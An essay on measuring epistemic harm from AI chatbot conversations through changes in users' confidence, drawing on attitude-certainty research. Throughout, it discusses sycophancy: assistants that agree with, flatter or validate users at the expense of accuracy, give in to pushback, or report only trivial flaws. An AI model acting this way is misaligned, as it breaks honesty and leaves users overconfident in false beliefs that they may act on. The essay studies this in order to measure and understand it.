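# Measuring epistemic harm from AI conversations through changes in confidence

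## Why a change in confidence can matter when an opinion stays the same

Conversations with AI chatbots can affect what people believe and how sure they are of it. Epistemic harm is damage to how well a person's beliefs and confidence fit the truth or the available evidence. The obvious way to look for it is to ask people for their opinion before and after a conversation and count how many switched sides, but this misses any effect on those who didn't switch.

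Suppose a man with flu thinks it 60% likely that antibiotics will cure it. This is false, because a virus causes flu and antibiotics act on bacteria. After talking to a chatbot, he is 90% sure. He would have answered "true" to a true-or-false question both before and after the conversation, so a test that only counts changed minds would miss the increase in his confidence. But he may now simply take the antibiotics left over from last winter, whereas he might well have asked a pharmacist if he were still only 60% sure.

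### Attitudes, beliefs and how sure people are of them

Social psychologists mostly study opinions as attitudes. *Attitudes*, a handbook chapter by Tormala and Rucker (2025), defines an attitude as a person's general evaluation of something, such as a candidate, a policy or a brand of coffee. Believing a claim, by contrast, means taking it to be true. Beliefs vary in strength, and philosophers call these strengths degrees of belief or credences. They are the central notion of *Bayesian Epistemology*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

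A person's stance is the side they take, such as for or against, or true or false. Extremity is how far their position is from a scale's neutral point. Suppose a survey about closing a street to cars uses a scale from 1 (extremely against) to 9 (extremely in favor), with 5 as neutral. Someone who marks 6 and someone who marks 9 have the same stance, but the person who marks 9 has a more extreme position.

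Suppose two neighbors both mark 7 on the 1-to-9 scale. One has lived on a car-free street for years and regards the matter as settled. The other read a leaflet this morning and would drop the view if anybody produced a decent argument against it. They have the same stance and the same extremity, but they differ in attitude certainty, the subjective sense of confidence or conviction a person has about an attitude. The scale doesn't measure this difference. Extreme attitudes tend to be more certain, but Tormala and Rucker describe the correlations among such features of attitudes as modest, and experimenters can sometimes change one feature without changing another.

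*Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (2014), a review of research on certainty, describes an imaginary case similar to the flu patient's. Two shoppers turn down the same salesperson. The first finds the pitch easy to refute and concludes that he must be right. The second nearly gives in, can't think of a good counterargument, and starts to wonder whether he is right. Both still dislike the product equally, but the first is now more certain of his opinion and the second less certain, which should affect how each responds the next time someone tries to sell him the product.

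Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker (2007), in *Unpacking attitude certainty*, divided certainty into clarity, the feeling that one knows what one's view is, and correctness, the feeling that one's view is right. A woman with high clarity and low correctness might know that she wants a street closed but accept that the neighbors who want it open may have the better case. The researchers found that repeatedly expressing a view affects clarity, while hearing whether other people share it affects correctness. A long chat with an agreeable assistant plausibly affects both, since the user keeps restating the view and something that sounds like another person keeps endorsing it.

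For claims that have a right answer, researchers usually measure confidence by asking people how likely it is that their answer or claim is right, typically from 0 to 100. Two people may both say that Madrid has more inhabitants than Rome, one with 55% confidence and the other with 95%. When people instead rate how likely a given claim is to be true, the side of 50 their rating falls on shows their stance, and its distance from 50 shows extremity and confidence together. The flu patient's rating moved 30 points without crossing 50. Attitude scales don't show how certain people are of an attitude, so researchers have to ask them separately and have only their self-reports as evidence.

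Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) gave the standard definition, that a person is calibrated if, over the long run, the share of claims that prove true equals the probability the person gave them. If only 70% of the claims someone rates at 80% turn out true, the person is overconfident, and if 95% do, the person is underconfident. The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus the share of answers that are right. In *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, Dorst (2020) gave several dozen people a short trivia quiz on which their confidence averaged 64% and 44% of their answers were right, a gap of 20 points.

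Good judgment requires more than good calibration. Someone who reports 70% confidence in every answer and gets 70% of them right has no gap between confidence and accuracy, but the ratings don't show which answers to trust. That person lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

### When a change in confidence is a harm

Being 90% sure of something false doesn't by itself make the flu patient overconfident, because a perfectly calibrated person is wrong about one in ten of the claims they hold at 90%. Lichtenstein and colleagues likewise note that a 70% rating isn't invalidated just because the single claim it was given to proves false. They contrast this with a judge who gives 70% to 10,000 independent claims, of which only 25 turn out true. Showing that conversations with a chatbot make people miscalibrated therefore requires measuring their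 confidence in many claims, some of them true.

In this single case, the man's confidence moved away from the truth, but that doesn't show whether he had good reason to change it. Dorst's paper, later published as *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (2023), is largely about this difference. He distinguishes a person's actual confidence, the share of their claims that are true, and the confidence that would be rational given their evidence. Calibration studies observe the first two and infer something about the third, but the inference can fail. If a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, 60% is the right confidence in heads for every toss, even if 100 tosses happen to produce only 30 heads.

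Dorst's other example is closer to the chatbot case. He prints the answers to his trivia quiz in a footnote, asks readers how sure they now are, and then admits that he inverted all of them. A reader who trusted the footnote was certain of three falsehoods but had done nothing irrational. Someone who relies on a usually dependable assistant when it is wrong has likewise done nothing irrational, but I think it would be a mistake to excuse the assistant for that reason.

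 The user's reasoning may be blameless, and the fit between his beliefs and the world is worse all the same.

The evidence standard asks whether the conversation contained enough to justify the change. Bayesian accounts tie a degree of belief to how strongly the evidence supports the claim, as the textbook chapter *Epistemology, Probability, and Science* explains, and for the flu patient Bayes' rule gives a figure. Confidence of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1, and 90% means odds of 9 to 1:

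$$\frac{0.9/0.1}{0.6/0.4} = \frac{9}{1.5} = 6$$

To justify this increase in confidence, the man would need evidence six times as likely to appear if antibiotics cure flu as if they don't. A well-run clinical trial could provide evidence that strong. But if the chatbot would have agreed with him whatever he believed, its agreement is equally likely whether or not antibiotics cure flu, so it doesn't justify any increase.

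A change in confidence is a harm, then, when it goes further than accuracy or the evidence justifies. Many changes are warranted. If the claim had been true and the chatbot had shown him a sound trial, the same 30-point increase would have been an improvement. Drops can be warranted too. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports experiments in which people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI that argued against it. Their belief fell, but by about 7 points less when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. Warning people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. These results suggest that people were mostly responding to evidence, though whether a given drop was warranted still depends on how good that evidence was.

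Unwarranted doubt is also a harm. A nurse who is 90% sure of a correct dose might be only 60% sure after talking to an assistant that keeps hedging. She would still give the same answer, so counting changed opinions would miss the harm, as it did with the flu patient. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) cites earlier research on how underconfident people may disregard correct intuitions and rely too heavily on outside advice. In the extreme case, people suspend judgment by declining to answer or saying "I don't know", which is sensible when the evidence is thin but a loss when it is good.

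Confidence can fall and still be too high. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), average confidence on the introductory trials fell from 87% before the conversation to 81% after it, but only 54% of the revised answers were right, so confidence was still 27 points too high. On the final trials, confidence fell from 95% to 81% and 71% of the revised answers were right, which left it 10 points too high.

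### Questions with an answer key and questions without one

These calculations are possible only when someone can check the answers. Lichtenstein and colleagues use the example of a forecaster who gives a probability of rain for tomorrow, when anyone can look at the gauge to see whether it rained. The claim about antibiotics can also be checked, but a question like "Should the city close this street to cars?" has no answer to check against. Nobody can work out what share of a person's value judgments are right, so the overconfidence gap is undefined for such judgments, and it would be wrong to call people overconfident merely because they hold a political view firmly.

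Researchers can still measure whether stance, extremity or certainty changed on such questions, but they need another standard to call the change a harm. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for studying models that could provide one. It compares how far a model shifts toward a user's opinion with how far an ideal Bayesian reasoner would shift on the same evidence. Researchers could apply this comparison to people, but they would face the same difficulty that Ye and colleagues point out, which is deciding what the rational baseline is.

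A more modest approach is to look at what people heard. For example, a supporter and an opponent of the street closure might each talk to the same assistant and hear only the arguments for their own side. Both would become more confident, and although neither could be shown to be wrong about the street, both would think the case more one-sided than it is. Most disputes about values also involve factual claims, such as how much traffic would move to the next street over, and these have correct answers, at least in principle.

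### Sycophancy, and why it should show up in confidence first

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to agree with, validate or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It arises partly because developers tune models on people's ratings of their answers, and people may reward agreeable answers as well as accurate ones. It is common. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, count agreement as sycophancy only when the user gives a cue, the model shifts toward it, and the shift reduces what they call epistemic integrity, which includes factual grounding and properly calibrated uncertainty. By that definition, an assistant that comforts the flu patient and tells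 him antibiotics won't help is not being sycophantic.

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" inconsistently. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, 94.3% of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but the experts disagreed about which behaviors count. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark of whether models give in to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on a benchmark of how models validate people who ask for advice. Ye and colleagues also note that most studies of sycophancy don't directly measure its effects on users' beliefs, and a sycophantic reply may not affect what its reader believes.

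Those effects are likely to appear more in confidence than in stance, because an assistant that takes the user's side gives the user no reason to leave it. The flu patient starts at 60% and hears only support for the view he already leans toward, so his confidence can move only upward. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) contrast sycophancy, which reinforces what the user already believes, with hallucination, in which a model introduces falsehoods. They observe that a chatbot is likely to give an affirming reply whether someone asks if films are getting longer or shorter. A user who sees only one of those replies may take it for independent support.

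Research on consensus has similarly found that people feel more sure that they are correct when they hear that others agree. But the students in the consensus experiment learned the opinions of fellow students, and people may not give a chatbot's agreement the same weight.

The expectation also has limits. Agreement can make people's attitudes more extreme as well as making them more confident. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports both effects, based on three experiments with 3,285 people. The outcome also depends on what the user reveals. If the nurse with the correct dose says that she is starting to doubt it, an agreeable assistant will support her doubt, and enough of this support could move her past the midpoint to the wrong answer.

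## What makes people feel certain: evidence from laboratory experiments

Agreement is only one of the things that make people surer of an opinion they already have. In *Consumer Conviction and Commitment*, Rucker, Tormala, Petty and Briñol reviewed decades of experiments on the causes of certainty and proposed that most of these causes work in the same way. People judge how good the basis for their attitude is, and become more certain if it impresses them or less certain if it disappoints them. Their certainty stays the same if they have no strong reaction to the basis or never consider it.

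### Six judgments behind a feeling of certainty

The researchers call these judgments appraisals and distinguish six of them. Suppose a woman wants her street closed to cars because she read about a town where a closure cut accidents. Her certainty would depend on how she answers questions like these:

- Accuracy: is the report about the town true?
- Completeness: does she know enough about closures, or could there be important facts she hasn't heard?
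- Relevance: does that town's experience tell her anything about her own street?
- Legitimacy: is this an acceptable basis for an opinion? (A juror may find a statement convincing and still accept the judge's instruction to disregard it.)
- Importance: do accidents matter more to her than, say, parking?
- Affective validation: does supporting the closure feel right?

Most experiments on the six factors concern accuracy and completeness, and the review cites no direct test of whether relevance affects certainty. Its evidence on importance includes a 1985 experiment in which Zakay asked participants which of two patients they would help first. Participants were surer of their decision when they based it on the patients' general health, which people in a pretest had considered most important, than when they based it on age or mental state.

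The framework is better at sorting results than at ruling any out. One cause can work through several appraisals, some raising certainty and others lowering it. A complicated message might leave readers less certain because it was hard to follow, or more certain because they read it several times and feel they missed nothing. The framework could also explain an experiment that found no effect, since the two effects might cancel out. It also covers only correctness, not clarity.

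### Agreement, repetition and first-hand experience

To test how agreement affects correctness, Petrocelli and colleagues asked undergraduates for their opinion of a new university policy, then told some that most other students agreed with them and the rest that only a minority did. The researchers had invented these results, but students who thought they were in the majority felt surer that their view was correct. Repeatedly expressing an attitude raised clarity but did not affect correctness. This makes sense, because stating an opinion five times makes it come to mind more readily but gives nobody a new reason to believe it.

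Other people's agreement can be good evidence, at least if they made up their minds independently. But according to *Consumer Conviction and Commitment*, people find agreement especially reassuring when the others reached the same conclusion in the same way, even though agreement among people who reasoned differently would usually deserve more weight.

First-hand experience also makes people more certain. Wu and Shaffer (1987) had participants choose between two peanut butters. Some tasted them, while others could only inspect the packaging, which listed the ingredients and other facts. The tasters were more confident of their preference. Their extra certainty looks justified, since tasting is a better way to find out which peanut butter they like. It's less clear which appraisal made them more certain. They may have trusted their own senses more than a label, or thought that taste matters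 more than ingredients.

### Feeling well informed

More information tends to make people more confident even when it doesn't make them more accurate, which can lead to overconfidence (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008). People also tend to be less certain when they notice what they don't know. In a 1992 experiment by Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and Herr, all participants read an equally incomplete description of a bicycle. Those who had first been prompted to think about several features, one of which the description left out, were less certain of their opinion of the bicycle than those who had received no prompt.

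People can feel more certain when information appears balanced. Rucker and colleagues (2008) gave participants a message promoting a mountain bike, and some versions suggested that the source had considered both positive and negative reactions to the bike. Readers of those versions were more certain of their attitudes, apparently because the information seemed more complete to them. According to the review, this happened only among people high in need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking.

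People are also surer of an attitude when they believe they have thought about it carefully. Barden and Petty (2008) argued that this belief has an effect separate from how much people actually think, and used false feedback to change only the belief. Wan and colleagues (2010) had participants read an advertisement for a new toothpaste. Mentally tired participants were more certain of their opinion of the toothpaste than rested participants were, because they thought they had read the advertisement more thoroughly. Presumably they mistook the extra effort of reading while tired for careful reading.

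Attempts to build on this work have been less successful. *Thinking Hard or Hardly Thinking?* (Lindenberger, 2025), a master's thesis, adapted Barden and Petty's method in two experiments with 180 and 174 Canadian students. The students read arguments for legal cannabis and took a ten-question quiz on them. Lindenberger then told some that they had answered two more questions correctly than the average student, which implied that they had thought deeply, and told others that they had answered two fewer. The feedback changed how deeply students believed they had thought (averages of 2.6 and 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 4 in the second experiment), but it had no detectable effect on how certain they were of their attitudes. After a further message against legalization, the least certain group in the second experiment was the students who had been distracted while reading the first message and then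 told they had done well on the quiz, roughly the opposite of what one would expect.

Lindenberger suspects that the manipulations were too weak, and even the students given discouraging feedback rated their own thinking at about the middle of the scale. *Attitude-Relevant Thought, Attitude Certainty, and Resistance to Persuasion* (DeAngelis, 2012), another master's thesis, had some students think about a topic and others think about something unrelated. It found no evidence that thinking about the topic raised certainty. DeAngelis varied actual thought, so this result doesn't directly contradict the claim about perceived thought. Still, I would put less weight on perceived thought as a cause of certainty than on consensus. Null results are harder to publish, and there may be other failures that nobody wrote up.

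### Ease

Haddock, Rothman, Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Forming judgments of attitude certainty, intensity, and importance*, asked people about doctor-assisted suicide. Before rating the strength of their attitude, participants had to come up with either three arguments, which is easy, or seven, which is hard. Some argued for their own opinion and others against it. People tend to be surer of an attitude when support for it comes to mind easily, so someone who quickly produces three reasons can end up surer than someone who struggles to produce seven. The same logic predicts that people who struggle to produce seven arguments against their own opinion will be surer of it than people who easily produce three, because the difficulty suggests that there aren't many objections.

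Ease of reading has a similar effect. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* describes an experiment by Norwick and Epley (2003) in which people were more certain that a statement was true when it was easy to read, although legibility has nothing to do with truth.

People interpret ease differently depending on their beliefs about good thinking. Tormala, Clarkson and Henderson (2011) had participants form an opinion on an unfamiliar topic, then told them that they had taken more or less time than most people. Participants who believed in careful thought became more certain when told they had been slow, while those who trusted their gut reactions became more certain when told they had been fast.

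### Winning and losing an argument

Experiments on resisting persuasion show most clearly that certainty can change while an attitude stays the same. Tormala and Petty (2002) gave participants a message that opposed their attitude and instructed them to argue against it. Everyone in the first experiment read the same message, but the researchers told some participants that its arguments were strong and others that they were weak. Both groups resisted the message and had similar attitudes afterward, but those who thought they had resisted strong arguments were more certain. A second experiment found the same result using arguments that actually differed in strength.

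Across the experiments, participants became more certain only when they thought the attack on their attitude was strong and noticed that they had resisted it. Resisting an attack they thought was weak left their certainty unchanged. The explanation is that people treat the argument as a test of their attitude, and passing a harder test is better evidence that the attitude is sound.

Later experiments found limits to the effect. It is more likely when people are thinking hard, and when the message comes from an expert. People who resist the message but feel they struggled become less certain, even though their attitudes haven't changed. Rydell, Hugenberg and McConnell (2006) eliminated the effect by leading participants to believe that people who resist persuasion are unintelligent and have poor insight into their own opinions.

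Two experiments in *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (2023) come close to a replication. In the first, 241 American students who favored drug testing for welfare recipients read a short message against it, after being told that it contained either the strongest or the weakest arguments on that side. They then wrote down their thoughts, and everyone received a score of 9 out of 10, supposedly from a computer analysis, regardless of what they had written. Some read that they had refuted the message very well, and others that their thoughts strongly supported their own opinion.

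Students who believed they had refuted the message averaged 7.0 on a nine-point certainty scale if they thought its arguments were strong and 6.1 if they thought them weak, though their attitudes did not detectably differ. Among students who believed they had supported their own opinion, describing the arguments as strong or weak made no detectable difference to certainty.

In the second experiment, 287 students read a proposal that students should work for their university or else pay out-of-state tuition. The difference in certainty was smaller, 6.9 against 6.4. The paper reports the same standardized effect size, 0.53, for both experiments, but the means and standard deviations in the second give about 0.34, which would put the difference close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Neither experiment included a group that read no message, so it's unclear whether resisting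 strong arguments raised certainty or resisting weak ones lowered it. Both may have happened, because in each experiment the certainty of students who believed they had supported their own opinion fell in between.

Trying and failing to argue against a message can also make people more certain of the view it persuades them to adopt. In research by Rucker and Petty (2004), an advertisement changed people's attitudes, and those who had tried hard to find fault with it were more certain of their new attitudes than those who had considered only its good points. They had not found enough problems to reject the message, so they concluded that the case for it must be good. How much people learn from failing to find fault depends on what they already know. For example, someone with no medical training learns little about a drug by finding nothing wrong with its advertisement.

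In many of these experiments, people's certainty changed although the arguments or facts in front of them stayed the same, but not every change was irrational. If a message contains the strongest case against drug testing and a reader can refute it, her view is more likely to be right than if she had refuted the weakest case. Participants drew a reasonable conclusion from a false description, much like a reader who trusted Dorst's inverted quiz answers. The same is true of the students who heard about an invented majority, but not of people who found a statement more believable because it was legible or became surer about toothpaste because they were tired.

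### What students in a single session can show

Participants report their own certainty, so some of these effects may come from participants guessing what answer would be appropriate. A student who has just read that she refuted a message very well might report high certainty because that answer seems to follow from the feedback. *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* acknowledges that it's unclear whether participants fully accepted the feedback about their thoughts.

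The participants were often students, whose average age in those two experiments was under 20, and they often considered products or university policies they had no history with. People may react differently when the subject is their marriage or their religion. *Meta Cognition and Resistance to Political Persuasion* describes itself as the first work to examine what such judgments about one's own thinking mean for real-world attitudes and behavior. Experiments that measure certainty a few minutes after a message also can't show whether an increase lasts until the next day, or builds up in someone who returns to the same conversation every evening for a month.

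### How a chatbot conversation might produce the same effects

None of these experiments involved a chatbot, so whether their findings apply to one still needs to be tested. Suppose the woman who wants her street closed spends an evening discussing it with an assistant. Restating her view may make her more certain of it. The assistant's agreement may be especially reassuring if it repeats her own reasons, since agreement raises people's certainty more when it comes with the same reasoning. If the assistant adds that she has clearly thought about this very carefully, she is getting much the same feedback as Barden and Petty's participants, possibly with as little basis.

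Asking for arguments could matter more, because it removes a signal people ordinarily rely on, the difficulty of coming up with reasons. On her own, she might think of three reasons for the closure and get stuck on the fourth, which would make her less sure. The assistant can supply seven as easily as three, in prose that reads smoothly whether or not the reasons are good. But her situation only loosely matches the experiment on doctor-assisted suicide, where participants were judging the ease of their own thinking. She may not treat the assistant's fluency as if it were hers.

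Assistants also often list the pros and cons of a proposal. In the mountain bike experiment, merely suggesting that the source had considered both sides made people more certain, so a short paragraph on drawbacks might reassure her even if it left out the best objection. Longer messages may also make people more certain by seeming more complete. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* predicts this effect, but nobody had tested it when the review appeared.

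Disagreement could make her surer too. If the assistant raises an objection and withdraws it as soon as she pushes back, she has apparently won an argument against a knowledgeable opponent, and resisting persuasion seems most likely to raise certainty in that situation. But if the assistant would have given in to any reply, winning gives her no evidence about the street. Asking it to look for flaws in her plan has the same problem if it reports only trivial ones, because she may conclude that a serious search found nothing serious.

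An assistant could also make her less certain by pointing out that nobody has measured how much traffic would move to the next street, which should work like the missing feature of the bicycle. Considering several possibilities may also lower her confidence. Koehler (1994) found that people who generated hypotheses for several possible outcomes, such as what a person's occupation might be, were less confident than people who generated a hypothesis for only one.

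These effects probably depend on how closely a person is paying attention. Rucker, Tormala, Petty and Briñol argue that people judge the basis of their attitudes mainly when they are willing and able to think hard. Someone may therefore be much surer after spending an hour carefully arguing with the assistant, but no surer after skimming its answer while making dinner.

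## What certainty does to persuasion and behavior

Now that the man with flu is 90% sure that antibiotics will cure him, he may take the leftover pills, and he may ignore a pharmacist who tells him they won't work. Research on attitude certainty gives some reason to expect both. Tormala and Rucker cite evidence that attitudes people are certain of resist persuasion better, last longer and predict behavior better than attitudes they doubt. People who are certain also argue for their views more, and usually think less carefully about new information.

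Some of this evidence comes from studies that measure people's certainty and then observe their behavior. These studies can't show that certainty caused the differences in behavior, because people who are certain of an attitude also tend to hold more extreme attitudes and feel better informed. Experiments that raise or lower certainty better show what happens when a chatbot makes someone more certain.

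### Resisting persuasion

Bassili (1996) measured certainty without trying to change it. He asked people about employment quotas, pornography laws and hate speech, then raised points against their views and asked whether these changed how they felt. People who were more certain tended to stand by their attitudes, which were also more stable over time. But Bassili argued that people's judgments about their own attitudes, including certainty, matter less for resistance than structural features such as how quickly an attitude comes to mind.

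DeAngelis's thesis found no evidence that thinking about a topic raises certainty. DeAngelis also examined the studies that reviewers cite as evidence that certainty makes people resist persuasion, and most had not tested that claim. Two of them, for example, did not test whether an argument could change someone's attitude. In one, people graded homework after receiving inaccurate information about the student. In the other, people gave their judgments publicly in small groups, where they could conform to the others.

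DeAngelis found one experiment that did, by Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker. As in their work on correctness, the researchers gave students false feedback about how many others agreed with them, then showed them a message opposing their view. Students who thought they were in the majority changed their attitudes less. But the feedback also made the message seem like a minority view to those students, while the others may have assumed it was the majority's. Messages with majority support tend to be more persuasive anyway, so the result may have had little to do with certainty.

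This count of one experiment was too low, because Tormala and colleagues (2006) had already found that people who lose certainty while rejecting a message can be easier to persuade the next time. The nurse who still gives the correct dose but is now only 60% sure of it could also be easier to persuade. But the criticism of the method applies widely, because most ways of changing certainty also change something else.

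DeAngelis designed the thesis experiment to avoid the problem. Some of the 199 students spent seven minutes writing about a proposed tuition increase, while the rest wrote about volunteering. At least a week later, 160 students returned, and about half of these read a message in favor of the increase. Since the writing task hadn't raised certainty (the averages were 5.1 and 5.3 on a seven-point scale), the experiment couldn't show what raising it does. The message moved attitudes by about half a point, and it had about the same effect on students who happened to be more certain at the start as on those who were less certain.

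More certain students were less likely to show any change between the two sessions, whether or not they read the message. Each extra point of certainty roughly halved the odds of a change. Because 81% of students changed at least slightly, halving the odds from there lowers the probability only to about 69%. Certainty may not be the cause of this stability. The most certain students were generally the most opposed to the increase, and the most common attitude score was the lowest possible. Students who chose the lowest option for every question in both sessions would count as stable however certain they were.

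The failed writing task shows why researchers need to check that certainty changed before they draw conclusions about its effects. The task may have failed because its instructions asked students to list both the pros and the cons of higher tuition, and DeAngelis suggests that a mixture of thoughts may not make people any surer.

Practice at defending a view may also help people resist persuasion. In a 1961 experiment, McGuire and Papageorgis had some people give reasons for a belief and others read arguments against it and refute them. When the researchers attacked the belief two days later, the people who had refuted arguments were more resistant. An assistant that only supplies supporting reasons might therefore leave a user feeling certain but poorly prepared for a good counterargument.

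### When certainty makes an attitude easier to change

Ambivalence means having both positive and negative reactions to the same thing. The woman who wants her street closed to cars might see only advantages, or she might want it closed while worrying about deliveries and parking. She could be certain in either case. If she has spent weeks weighing the arguments, she may be quite sure that both sides have a point.

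In *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty*, Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker (2008) argued for the amplification hypothesis, which holds that certainty strengthens whatever effect an attitude already tends to have. Researchers had generally assumed that certainty hardens any attitude. Under the amplification hypothesis, certainty should make one-sided attitudes more resistant to persuasion, since they already tend to resist it, but should make ambivalent attitudes easier to change, since they already tend to give way.

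Testing this requires varying certainty and ambivalence separately. *An Amplification Perspective on Attitude Certainty* (Tormala and Clarkson, 2009) describes an experiment in which participants read reviews of a new department store. Some got reviews that all agreed, which gave them one-sided attitudes, while others got conflicting reviews, which made them ambivalent. Within each group, the reviews came from either a credible source, which made participants more certain, or a less credible one. Everyone then read a persuasive message about the store.

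Among participants with one-sided attitudes, those who were less certain changed their opinion more, as the usual view predicts, but among ambivalent participants, those who were more certain changed more. The same pattern had appeared in an earlier experiment in which participants read about a person instead of a store.

Reviews from a credible source may be better evidence, so people may have had good reason to stick to what they had read, however certain they felt. This could explain the result for one-sided attitudes but doesn't obviously explain the reversal for ambivalent ones. Another experiment avoided this problem by changing participants' certainty with a task that brought feelings of confidence or doubt to mind. Greater certainty made one-sided attitudes better predictors of how likely participants said they were to shop at the store, and made ambivalent attitudes worse predictors.

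Someone with a mixed attitude can be sure of an opinion and still be easy to talk out of it. Luttrell, Petty and Briñol (2020), in *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, explain this by changes in what comes to mind. She may think mostly of the advantages one day and the drawbacks the next, perhaps because of a conversation or a news story. If she trusts her reactions, she'll go along with whichever one she has at the time. Certainty may also make her keener to resolve the conflict, which could lead her to look for more information.

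Opinions about department stores that people first heard of ten minutes earlier are very different from most beliefs that matter, so Luttrell and colleagues looked at a survey of registered Florida voters. The voters said in early 1999 whether they were pro-choice or pro-life, and answered the same question again that June. About 75% gave the same answer both times. The survey had also asked whether they thought their views on abortion were "absolutely correct" and whether they had mixed feelings and beliefs about the issue.

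Across the whole sample, certainty did not predict whether voters changed their answer. Among voters with few mixed feelings, each extra point of certainty on a five-point scale was associated with about 31% lower odds of changing. Among voters with very mixed feelings, each extra point was associated with about 13% higher odds, but this increase could be due to chance.

Three earlier studies of students, on organic food, alcohol and the politician Mitt Romney, found a clearer reversal. The Florida survey may have missed one because it recorded only which category people chose, or because few people change their minds about abortion. All four studies measured certainty without changing it, so they can't establish cause. Together with the experiments, they provide good evidence that certainty protects one-sided attitudes more than mixed ones. It is less clear whether certainty destabilizes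 mixed attitudes outside the laboratory.

### From certainty to action

Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, combined 88 studies and found an average correlation of .38 between attitudes and later behavior. The correlation was higher for attitudes that people were certain of, that were stable, that came to mind quickly, that rested on direct experience, or that involved feelings and beliefs that agreed with each other. On average, each of these five features made a difference about as large as the gap between correlations of .20 and .53. Because that figure averages all five, it doesn't show how much certainty contributes by itself.

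Glasman and Albarracín (2006) combined 41 studies in which people formed an attitude toward something new, such as a type of puzzle or a proposed university exam, and then had a chance to act on it. The average correlation between attitude and behavior was .52. It was .59 in studies with more certain participants and .52 in those with less certain ones, but this difference was not statistically significant.

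Only 12 studies contributed to that comparison, and they differed in many other ways. When Glasman and Albarracín compared groups within the same research report, greater certainty was associated with a closer match between attitude and behavior. But the result was no longer significant when they used more precise estimates of the effect in each study. The evidence for one-sidedness was stronger. Attitudes based on one-sided information correlated with behavior at .57, compared with .43 for attitudes based on mixed information.

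One of the included studies, by Fazio and Zanna, shows how certainty can overlap with other influences, in this case direct experience. Among people who had tried a set of puzzles, the correlation between attitude and behavior was .68 for the more certain and .49 for the less certain. Among people who had only learned about the puzzles secondhand, the figures were .51 and .37. Both certainty and experience seem to strengthen the link between attitude and behavior, but with only 10 to 22 people in each group, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

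If certainty makes people more likely to act on an attitude, it may do so partly by helping the attitude last. Research cited in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* finds that more stable attitudes predict later behavior better. The amplification experiments suggest that certainty helps attitudes last mainly when they are one-sided.

Certainty can affect what people intend to do even when their attitudes are equally favorable. In experiments described in a conference summary, Rucker and Dubois gave people messages about a hotel that left them liking it equally but with different levels of certainty about their opinion. Those who felt more certain reported stronger intentions to buy.

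Intentions are easier to measure than actions but can be misleading. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008), in *Emerging perspectives on the structure and function of attitude strength*, describe research on voters that measured how certain people were of a policy attitude and how important it was to them. Both predicted whether people said they would vote, but only importance predicted whether they did. The same caution applies to experiments on AI advice that ask people whether they are willing to apologize.

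Voters who were certain of their policy attitude and also considered it important were especially likely to do things like write to a public official or attend a meeting about a political issue. Someone who becomes more certain about a question she barely cares about may not change her behavior.

How extreme an attitude is isn't a reliable substitute for how certain it is when predicting action. Bechler and colleagues (2021) asked Americans about candidates for Congress and later asked how they had voted. Moving from slight opposition to slight support made a large difference to whether people voted for a candidate, while moving from slight to extreme support made little. A conversation that pushes a supporter from 6 to 9 on a nine-point scale might therefore affect their vote less than the size of the shift suggests.

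### Speaking up and taking in new information

People who are certain of their attitudes are more likely to express them and try to persuade others, according to research that Tormala and Rucker cite. Feeling that their view is correct may matter more here than knowing clearly what it is, since people who think they are right also tend to think others should agree. An agreeable assistant could therefore affect people who never used it, because a user it makes surer may try harder to convince friends.

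Those friends might pick up the opinion but less of the certainty. Rucker and Dubois had people read a message about a hotel and write their own for the next person, in chains of four. Opinions of the hotel passed along the chain largely intact, but expressions of certainty faded. People passed on more of their certainty when a crossword puzzle containing words about certainty had first brought it to mind. An assistant that keeps telling users they are right might have a similar effect, though these experiments did not involve AI assistants.

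Certainty usually makes people less careful with new information. In several experiments, researchers made some people feel certain of an attitude and others uncertain, and the uncertain people processed relevant information more carefully. This is one way false confidence could last, since the man with flu may skim the leaflet that would have corrected him. Tormala and Rucker also cite exceptions, so a drop in certainty doesn't guarantee careful reading.

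Uncertainty does not guarantee balanced reading either. People who are certain often favor information that supports their view, but research by Sawicki and colleagues (2011) indicates that uncertain people sometimes do so even more, perhaps because they want reassurance. Someone who has begun to doubt a belief might ask a chatbot for reasons to keep it, and if the chatbot complies, the doubt will have led them to less accurate information.

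### What to record alongside certainty

Researchers who find that a chatbot makes users more certain can't assume that those users are also harder to correct or more likely to act. That is a reasonable prediction for users who see only one side of an issue, but when users have mixed views, greater certainty may not protect those views against the next argument and could even make them less stable. Researchers therefore need to measure ambivalence as well as certainty.

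Researchers can't infer ambivalence from certainty, because changing how certain people are doesn't necessarily change how ambivalent they are. A conversation could also affect both. If an assistant gives a woman only reasons to close her street, she may become more certain and less ambivalent. If it lists benefits and drawbacks, she may become more certain because she feels well informed, but also more ambivalent. Her certainty score could rise by the same amount in both cases, but the consequences could differ when a neighbor objects.

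An ordinary scale from "against" to "in favor" doesn't measure ambivalence either, since people may choose the midpoint because they are torn or because they don't care. Researchers can instead ask how positive someone's favorable reactions are and, separately, how negative their unfavorable ones are. Thompson, Zanna and Griffin (1995) combined the two answers, here called *P* and *N*, in a formula:

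$$\text{ambivalence} = \frac{P + N}{2} - |P - N|$$

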